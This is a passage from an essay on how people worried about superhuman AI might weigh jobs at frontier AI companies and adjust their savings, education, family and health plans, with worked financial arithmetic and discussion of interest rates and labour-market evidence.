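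People at every company can also tell themselves "better us than them." If researchers at three rivals are each sure that their own employer is the most careful, at least two of the groups are wrong, so being sure isn't much evidence. Someone who relies on this argument should be willing to help a competitor that turns out to be safer. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), once promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and assist it. An OpenAI engineer who accepts the argument and trusts the index has a reason to apply to Anthropic.

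### Access and influence on the inside

Whether a safety researcher should work at a frontier AI company depends on whether they can do something there that they couldn't do elsewhere. They can justify working there even if they don't believe the company should exist, just as an engineer can do good by improving the brakes on a dangerous car even if the factory should never have opened.

Researchers at these companies get access to the best models. Amodei thinks pausing AI made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or cheating, but he considers today's models a "gold mine". If he is right, some of the most useful research requires the newest models and knowledge of how a company trains them.

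The commitment to outside evaluators slightly weakens the argument from access. A METR employee with continuing access to Anthropic can look for faults in its models without drawing a salary from the company. But an outsider can't redesign the training, so the argument is stronger for people who would change how a company builds its models than for people who would test them.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he explains that he would help write the document setting out the character and values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. He thought the job might be his best way to reduce the risk from AI, but said he was uncertain. He also supports restraint in building more capable AI, and he intended to keep thinking independently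 and in public.

Carlsmith's case shows how narrow the argument for taking such a job can be. Few people write such a document, and each decision in it may affect millions of conversations and perhaps the behaviour of later models. His reasons don't apply to an engineer whose job is to make training cheaper. He stressed that he was speaking only for himself, but he showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, so readers can't know whether he would otherwise have been blunter.

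80,000 Hours also advises people to judge the particular job. In its career review of frontier AI companies, it says some jobs could be among the best ways to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, while others could do substantial harm. It is most wary of jobs that mainly make models more capable.

Insiders can also object. Hubinger and Marks contradicted their industry's reassuring tone publicly, under their own names, and the public took notice because they were insiders. But a company can make this harder. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post about Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum, alleges that the company put concealed non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism, into severance agreements and backed down only after OpenAI had been criticised for doing the same. Anyone who takes a job partly to speak up should find out what they would have to sign when they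 leave.

### Lending a company talent and a good name

The case against joining is that safety staff, besides doing research, help a company recruit other people, reassure customers and persuade governments to trust it. The company can use these benefits to build more capable models.

This complaint is central to *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic went public. It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reports the related charge that Anthropic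 had retreated from its promises on regulation.

The signatories disagree about a great deal. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for decades, and Guillaume Verdon, whom *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) links to e/acc, a movement that wants faster technological progress. Some signatories run AI companies of their own. They can't all want Anthropic to slow down, so the statement is poor evidence that leaving Anthropic would help. It does more to show that people far outside the safety movement think Anthropic profits from its reputation for caution.

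Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed. The institute's index ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. The signature and the ranking are consistent because a company can be safer than its competitors and still be unsafe. The ranking is useful to someone choosing between Anthropic and xAI, but whether a C+ is good enough matters more to someone choosing between Anthropic and a university.

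Anthropic replies that its record goes beyond branding. Amodei says the company has always spent a substantial share of its effort on studying AI's risks and telling the public about them, and that it has argued for regulation even when critics accused it of hype. According to paddo, a spokesperson told CBS after Coxon left that Anthropic had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. That may well be true, but the spokesperson was comparing Anthropic with its rivals, and Coxon had complained that none of these companies is safe enough.

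Safety work can also help a company sell its products, as Christiano's work on human feedback did at OpenAI. Nolan reports that executives at both companies see no inherent conflict here, because more powerful models also tend to follow their users' intentions better. They accept, though, that the results can be worse when a more powerful model does go wrong. A safety researcher whose method makes a model fit to release should therefore ask whether the company would have released the model without it. If not, the method has brought the release forward as well as making it safer.

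Similar worries apply to people who advertise these jobs. In July 2024, Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from its job board. He argued that OpenAI had broken promises to its own safety team, and that a listing would lead inexperienced people to trust the company. 80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI's safety and security jobs, arguing that the work was valuable and that a listing did not endorse the employer. That reply is reasonable for applicants who read the warnings, but many won't, so a job board that lists such jobs should put the main objections next to the listings.

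### Acting together

Employees of the leading AI companies had already called for different conditions before Coxon raised the question. On 28 July 2026, they published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the petition as a request for the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. A copy made on the day of publication lists 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By September there were more than 1,300, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

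The petition asks for an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, but as The Decoder points out, it doesn't ask anyone to stop or pause. According to the petition's text, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' choice about slowing down as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by defecting. A single resignation has the same problem on a smaller scale. The company can hire somebody else, and if it can't, its rivals move ahead. A rule that covers every company avoids both problems because it applies to the work no matter who does it.

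In the illustrative field of 5,000 researchers, each 1% change in labour changes the rate of progress by 0.4%. If 1,200 average researchers left for good, progress would be about 10% slower, a delay of nearly four months over three years. If new recruits replaced half of their work, the delay would fall to under two months. A six-month pause that bound every company would delay AI by six months without anyone having to give up a career.

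A petition only makes such a pause more likely. If this one raised the chance by five percentage points, the expected delay would be nine days, or about 11 minutes for each of 1,200 signatories. That is much less than the two hours of delay an average researcher might gain by leaving. Signing is still well worth doing, because it takes almost no time and doesn't stop anyone from leaving later, but it is a poor reason to think one has done enough.

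The petition also asked for something the employers were willing to accept. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. A demand that cost the companies money would be a harder test of what employees can achieve. Staff made a more pointed demand in February, when more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter backing Anthropic's refusal to let the US government use its AI for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the time, so the letter put pressure on both companies to refuse the same uses.

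Employees who want to go further could make conditional promises. For example, an engineer might agree to refuse work on a particular training run if 300 colleagues at three companies do the same. Nobody has to act until enough people have signed, so nobody loses a job by refusing alone. The scheme needs someone trustworthy to keep the list, and some people who signed would back out. It would also work badly if only the most careful people signed, because the run would then go ahead without them.

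Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, which is a good reason to address a petition to Washington. The government may still refuse. Axios notes that about 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and that officials fear losing the lead to China.

### Pretraining, safety and policy posts

These arguments have different weight for different jobs.

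| Job | Effect on the arrival date | How it could reduce the risk | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Brings it forward | Helps a careful company to stay ahead | Does nothing for safety if "better us" is wrong |
| Safety research | Smaller, mostly through better products | Finds faults and makes training safer | The company may ignore the findings |
| Policy | Small | Helps to create rules that bind every company | The employer decides which rules to support |

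Pretraining work is the hardest to justify for anyone who shares Coxon's fears, because the case for it depends entirely on the company being much safer than its rivals. A pretraining researcher could still sign petitions and raise concerns, but so could someone in a safety role. People who expect superhuman AI to go well, as the Mechanize founders do, don't have this problem.

A safety researcher who runs the tests used to decide whether a model is ready has a chance to delay a bad release, while one who trains the model to be more agreeable may mostly be improving a product. Before accepting a job, a candidate can ask for an example of a safety result that delayed or changed a release. If the company can't give one, its models may have been good enough not to need a delay or change, but more likely its safety team has little influence.

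A policy post could matter more than either, since a law requiring outside evaluators at every frontier company would do more than one company's promise. But policy staff argue for their employer's position in public, even when they disagree with it. Someone who wants stricter rules than the company does would usually be better placed in government or at a non-profit. The company post makes sense for someone who holds views close to the company's or has real influence over its position.

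### Pay and shares

Money makes these questions harder to answer honestly. A researcher with $2 million in unvested shares would lose them by resigning, and so has a strong reason to find "better us than them" convincing. Because shares usually vest in instalments, another payment is nearly always a few months away, which gives the researcher a reason to put off the decision.

Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. Carlsmith accepted equity, and said he would arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value. He acknowledged that some risk of bias would remain. One commenter replied that a person who helps judge whether Claude's character is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if it isn't. That objection is strong, especially for a job like Carlsmith's. Refusing the shares would have removed only part of the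 problem, because he already owned stock in other companies that would gain from AI.

People can reduce the bias that comes from owning company shares, but not remove it. They can sell the shares as soon as the rules allow, keep their spending low enough to live on an ordinary salary, or take higher pay instead of equity. Promising the shares to charity helps less than it seems to, because a donor also wants the gift to be large. It also helps to imagine having already sold the shares and ask whether the job would still be worth taking for the salary alone.

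Colleagues can bias people as much as money does. Lambert thinks many employees of frontier companies, especially Anthropic, have lost touch with how the rest of the world sees AI, and describes a "religious energy" among them. A researcher who hears the same forecasts from colleagues every day may stop noticing that Erdil or Ord disagrees. Friends outside the industry offer some protection, though groups that campaign against AI companies have shared assumptions too.

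### Deciding in advance when to leave

People get used to their surroundings, so it is easier to recognise a reason for leaving if they wrote it down before they joined. Good tests describe events that an outsider could check. A researcher might decide to reconsider the job if:

- the company drops a written safety commitment without an equally strong replacement;
- a manager asks them to hide or soften a dangerous result;
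- the company releases a model that its own safety team judged unready;
- a year passes in which they can't name any decision that went better because they were there.

The first test came up in February 2026, when, as Stanciuc reports, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on what safeguards it needs before developing AI further. An employee who had written down that test in 2025 would have had to think hard about leaving, while one who hadn't could easily have accepted the change as a sensible response to competition.

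Dropping a promise to stop might have been a sensible response, since one company stopping alone may achieve little if its rivals will go ahead regardless. These tests should therefore lead to a review rather than automatic resignation. But the employee should then be able to explain what has replaced the promise, and to convince someone who doesn't work at the company. It helps to give the list of tests to such a person at the start and set a date every six months to go through it together.

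The tests also depend on why someone took the job. If they came for access to models, that reason no longer holds once an outside evaluator can offer the same access. If they came because the company was more cautious than its rivals, that reason weakens as much when a rival becomes more cautious as when the company becomes less so. Someone who joined to speak up should check whether they have ever done so, because a person who keeps saving their influence for a more important occasion may leave without using it.

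## What should change in savings, education and family plans?

A sound choice about money, a degree or children should look acceptable whether or not superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Most ordinarily prudent choices pass this test with small adjustments. Choices that fail it are mostly ones people can't undo.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has based his retirement planning only on short timelines. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares last paid into his 401(k), an American retirement account, about ten years ago. Soares now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left, in which case he would not need the savings.

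Someone who skipped saving $10,000 a year over the same period, and could have earned 5% a year above inflation, now has about $126,000 less. Over another 25 years that would have grown to about $426,000, enough to pay out $17,000 a year at a 4% withdrawal rate. *Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026) gives the average retiree's Social Security payment as $2,095 a month, or about $25,000 a year. The skipped savings would have raised that income by about two-thirds.

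Others reasoned this way before Soares. Employees of the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. But the employees who lived to retire still had to cover their expenses.

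### Three futures for a retirement fund

Superhuman AI could make savings useless by killing the people who own them. It could make savings unnecessary by making everyone rich, as Elon Musk expects. Fortune reports his prediction that AI and robots will make work optional within 10 to 20 years and money irrelevant. Or it could make savings more valuable, if wages collapse and people have to live on what they own.

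Savings make no difference if their owner is dead or everyone is rich. Suppose the chance of one or the other within 30 years is 40%. (This is separate from the illustrative 40% chance that superhuman AI arrives before 2030. AI could arrive and leave people still needing money.) The chance that savings still matter is then 60%, and spreading the loss evenly over the period gives

0.6^(1/30) ≈ 0.983

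A 60% chance of needing the money in 30 years works like a loss of 1.7% a year. A return of 5% above inflation is therefore worth about 3.2%, because 1.05 × 0.983 ≈ 1.032. At a 5% return, $1,000 grows to about $4,300 over 30 years, and multiplying that by 60% gives an expected value of about $2,600.

| Chance that savings make no difference in 30 years | Equivalent yearly loss | What a 5% real return is worth | What a 3% real return is worth |
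|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| 40% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| 60% | 3.0% | 1.8% | −0.1% |
| 80% | 5.2% | −0.5% | −2.4% |

So a 40% chance weakens the case for saving but doesn't remove it. How much less to save depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value. In a simple model, a 1% rise in spending is worth the same to a rich person as to a poor one. Someone who would normally save 15% of their income then gives retirement 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, times the weight of spending now. The 40% chance multiplies that weight by 0.6, giving 0.106, so the best savings rate falls to 0.106/1.106, or 9.6%. That rate is much lower than 15% but still well above Soares's zero.

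Soares's own forecast does justify a decision to stop saving, at least by this arithmetic, but the danger is that the forecast is wrong. A 50% chance of having no use for money after ten years is like losing 6.7% a year, which is more than a 5% return can make up.

Money in a retirement account is also easier to withdraw than people often assume. Mowshowitz points out that an American can empty one in about a week for a 10% penalty plus the tax due, and that within a few years the tax advantages can outweigh the penalty. If an employer adds $500 to a worker's $1,000 contribution, and the worker owns the match immediately, the worker could withdraw the full $1,500 and have $1,350 after the penalty, before income tax. Taking the employer's contribution therefore makes sense on almost any timeline.

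For many households, building an emergency fund is more urgent. According to Fortune, only 55% of American adults have enough saved to cover three months' expenses. Such a fund would help someone who loses a job to AI in 2028, and just as much in an ordinary recession.

### If wages fall and capital gains

Wages have risen over two centuries of automation, and most economists expect automation to keep creating at least as many opportunities as it destroys. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains why AI that can do all human work might lower wages instead. If companies can add AI workers much faster than they can add factories, machines and land, each worker, human or artificial, has less to work with and produces less.

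A textbook formula shows how large the effect could be. Suppose output is K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is capital and L is labour, and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100 while capital stays the same. Wages then fall by 84%, and the income from each unit of capital rises about 16-fold. Someone who earned $60,000 from a job and $5,000 from investments would get about $9,500 from the job and $79,000 from the investments. A neighbour with the same job and no investments would have only the $9,500.

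The figures ignore taxes, benefits and falling prices. The fall in wages might not last, because wages would return to their old level if the stock of capital also grew 100-fold, but the years in between could be very hard for a household. The gains would go to people who own shares, land or machines, while people who own fixed-payment bonds would receive the same payments as before.

The possibility of a wage collapse can cancel the discount on saving altogether. If there is still a 40% chance that savings make no difference, but also a 20% chance that wages collapse and each dollar saved is worth three times as much as usual, the average value is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the same as it would be without considering superhuman AI. If the chance of collapse is only 10%, a 5% return is worth about 4.2%.

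*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, leaves out this possibility when it advises people to take the family trip to Italy now. It argues that the future will probably go either so well that money is plentiful or so badly that nobody travels, and concludes that people in their 30s or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than after 2050. One trip is easy to defend because the family gets the holiday whatever happens, but that doesn't justify a habit of spending every spare dollar. In the comments, the post's author puts the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2037 at over 80%, which leaves up to a one-in-five chance of a later date.

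When a reader recommends building up capital, the same author replies that most people won't have time to save enough to live on. That is probably true if superhuman AI arrives soon, but savings don't have to last a lifetime to be useful. Two years' expenses would give a family time to move, retrain or wait for the government to act.

In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) put the question to LessWrong in November, and both people who replied were against stopping. One of them, Ustice, was being more careful with money than before. Ustice wrote that even someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years needs a plan for the other 20%. Two replies can't show what people in general are doing, but expecting short timelines is common on the forum.

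Buying shares in AI companies could hedge against falling wages, but it has two drawbacks. Mowshowitz advised against investing in companies that might be short of funds, because the money would speed up the technology his readers feared. The shares can also fall sharply, as they did in the sell-off of November 2026, while a household still needs its savings. A fund that owns thousands of companies would gain less from an AI boom but lose less if the boom ended. People who work at AI companies have even more reason to spread their investments, because their salaries already depend on the industry.

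### What interest rates show

If most investors expected superhuman AI soon, interest rates should be much higher. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, show that this holds whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract lenders. In a standard approximation, the *real* interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is

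r ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + θ × growth

where θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, no risk of extinction, θ equal to 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10% instead, it is 11%. If they expect ordinary growth and a 5% risk of extinction each year, it is 8%.

In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They thought either AI that transforms the economy was unlikely to arrive for decades, or markets were badly underestimating it. In an appendix, they explain that they chose real interest rates over share prices because real rates affect the price of every asset.

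Real rates have since gone up. Robertson (2026), in *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reported in August that the real rate on 30-year American government bonds was around 3%, close to its highest in 18 years. The economist Menzie Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, found that most of the rise in 10-year bond yields since February was in the real rate, so fear of inflation can't explain most of it.

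Rates would rise like this if investors had started to believe in short timelines, but more ordinary causes would also raise them. Robertson reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The American government was borrowing about 6% of national income, and central banks had stopped buying bonds. The technology companies' borrowing shows that they expect AI to be profitable, but a data centre can pay for itself without AI surpassing human experts at anything.

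Two falls in AI shares give conflicting evidence about why long-term interest rates are high. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) studied the first week of November, when investors feared tighter rules on data centres. Rates on two-year and 10-year loans fell, but the rate implied for 10-year loans starting a decade from now did not. Brooks concludes that government deficits, not AI, are keeping long-term rates high. But long-term rates did fall during an AI scare three weeks earlier. In *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, Yardeni (2026) records that the 30-year rate dropped by a tenth of a percentage point in a day, to 5.43% before adjusting for inflation, although two reports had just shown higher inflation than expected. Neither episode lasted long enough to settle the question.

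The level of rates is better evidence than these movements. If most investors agreed with Soares, the risk of extinction alone would add about seven percentage points to the real rate on a 10-year loan. That rate is under 3%. In mid-October the 10-year rate before inflation was 5.10%, and at the end of that month investors expected inflation of 2.36%. By late November their expectation had fallen to 2.15%, according to 金融界's *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. But a 40% chance that money will make no difference within 30 years would add only 1.7 points to a 30-year rate, and a real rate of 3% could include that. Today's rates are therefore good evidence that few investors expect extinction within a decade, but they do little to rule out a moderate chance of great change within three decades.

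Investors could also be wrong without anyone correcting them. Normally, a person who spots a mistaken price can profit by trading on it, but the money would be useless after human extinction and unnecessary if everyone became wealthy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, they might save more to afford them, which would push interest rates down.

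The higher rates give households a reason to save more than they would have in 2023. They can now lend to the American government for 30 years at about 3% a year above inflation. Even after the loss of 1.7% a year, that leaves a return of about 1.3%.

### Skills and degrees

For most families, future wages are worth much more than their investments, so choosing which skills to learn matters more than choosing which funds to buy. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd argues that technologists are too quick to predict unemployment, because automating part of a job often raises wages and employment in that job.

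Radiologists are his main example. People have long expected AI to replace them because it reads images well, yet American radiologists now earn about $500,000 a year and their numbers have grown. They spend only about a third of their time on images. If AI halves that time, each radiologist can do 20% more work, and hospitals will still need as many of them if demand also grows by 20%.

Automation can increase the number of jobs in an occupation for years before that number falls, as happened with bank tellers. In Todd's account, cash machines halved the staff that each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to open. Banks opened so many that the total number of tellers rose for 20 years. The number fell when customers began to bank on their phones and no longer needed branches.

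Todd expects four kinds of skill to gain value as automation spreads:

- skills that AI will find hard to take over completely, such as complex physical work and judgement in messy situations;
- skills that make AI more useful, such as reviewing the code it writes;
- skills that produce things people would buy far more of if they were cheaper, such as healthcare (nobody wants to file a second tax return);
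- skills that people value because a human provides them, such as caregiving.

He thinks a student who could become a consultant would do better to look for office work that depends on social or management skills than to train as a plumber. Consultants earn so much more that their pay could fall, and plumbers' pay could rise, for a long time before the two were equal. AI should only sway someone towards a trade if they were already undecided between that and college, and even then robots will eventually be able to do the work.

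The evidence on young workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, although total headcount had not fallen discernibly. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

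These findings can all be true. An employer who expects AI to take over junior work can stop recruiting long before dismissing anyone, which would reduce hiring but not headcount, as in France. The Canadian result suggests that a weak economy can also keep young people out of work, and that researchers who study only exposed jobs might blame AI for it. Whatever the cause, a student's first job may be hard to get, so paid work and real projects during a degree are worth more than they used to be.

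Nobody knows what wages will do in the long run. Todd cites a model by Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold even after AI can do every job, then crash some years later, once companies use AI everywhere. If people keep even 1% of tasks, wages might go on rising indefinitely. A worker whose pay jumps can't tell whether a crash will follow. Saving a good part of the increase protects them if it does, and they lose little if it doesn't.

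### Children

In *Raising children on the eve of AI*, Julia Wise (2024), who has three children, asks whether it is fair to have children who might not live to grow up. She thinks a reasonably happy life that ends early is better than no life. She also thinks most children are having a good time by about the age of one, so another 5, 10 or 20 years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they are glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. Wallace (2025) opens a New York magazine article on the same subject, *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child*, with Wise's essay.

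Wise admits that this argument for having children assumes the worst outcome is death. The argument fails if superhuman AI might bring something worse, such as lasting torture, and she advises undecided people to think harder about that case. Mowshowitz also recommends having children, and would make an exception for only a handful of people who are uniquely placed to reduce the danger. Wise is more willing to accept that some people may put their work first, but she thinks a field would suffer if its members came to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication.

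*Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* gives riskier advice, telling women not to rush. It predicts that having a baby in one's 40s will be about as routine in the 2030s as having one in one's 30s is today. It makes a fair point that fear of infertility can push people into settling for the wrong partner. But a woman of 36 who wants children and waits seven years for new fertility treatments will be 43 at the end of 2033. On the illustrative split of arrival dates, there is a 46% chance that superhuman AI won't have arrived by then. Even if it has, doctors may still be testing the treatments. If she has a child now and the treatments do arrive, she has lost very little, so waiting for this reason alone fails the test.

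Wise's children go to school as usual. She compares today's parents to those of 1750, who were preparing their sons to be blacksmiths just before the factories came. It would still have been a mistake to stop teaching the trade then, because the factories took a long time to replace it. After the pandemic, she doubts her children would be happier at home even if school turned out to be useless.

She has made smaller changes. The family travels more, even when it means missing some school, and she tries to live as though life might be short. A friend suggested not building a child's self-image around a future career. These changes would do a child little harm if ordinary life continues.

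Neither Mowshowitz nor Wise, both parents, thinks it helps to press the danger of AI on children. Wise's children worry more about pandas losing their habitat than about AI. Mowshowitz wouldn't hide the danger from his children, just as he wouldn't hide the risk of nuclear war, but he sees no use in telling a child that they may not live to grow up.

### Debt, health and exhaustion

Borrowing heavily in the belief that nobody will have to repay most clearly fails the test. Someone who borrows $50,000 at 8% at the end of 2026, with everything due at the end of 2033, will owe about $85,700. On the illustrative split, there is a 46% chance that superhuman AI won't have arrived by then. Mowshowitz adds that a borrower who means to repay has to start saving well before the due date, and so gains little extra to spend.

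Mowshowitz makes an exception for mortgages, and Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, also sees a possible advantage in long fixed-rate loans. If an AI boom pushes interest rates up, the borrower keeps the lower rate. This case is weaker now that mortgage rates are much higher, so a family taking out a mortgage should be able to afford the payments on its present income. It should also consider how hard it would be to sell the house and move if local jobs disappeared.

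Looking after one's health is clearly worthwhile even if medicine never improves. *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* argues that if AI leads to much longer lives, a young person who dies in a motorcycle accident loses far more than the usual 45 years or so. Accidents, suicide and homicide account for about 58% of deaths among Americans aged 15 to 44, so driving sober and getting help for depression matter more at that age than most medical worries.

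Overwork is harder to judge, because someone who expects the end in two years can make a reasonable case for it. Suppose a researcher gets 30% more done in 2027 by giving up sleep, friends and holidays, then burns out and works at half their normal rate. The burnout cancels out the extra 0.3 years' work after 0.6 years, in August 2028. If the 40% chance that superhuman AI arrives before 2030 is spread evenly over three years, the chance that it arrives early enough for the overwork to have been worthwhile is only about one in five.

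Mowshowitz thinks living only for pleasure can be fun for a day, a week or perhaps a month, but comes to feel empty over years. He also thinks people with no plans for an ordinary future start to dread it. He has seen people upend their lives over a belief that had spread through their social circle and later looked unfounded. Having given up so much, they found it hard to admit the mistake.

Todd finds he worries less when he has worked out what he can do and is doing it. People who don't want to change careers can still give money or help build political support for a slowdown, and neither requires them to empty a pension or put off having a child.
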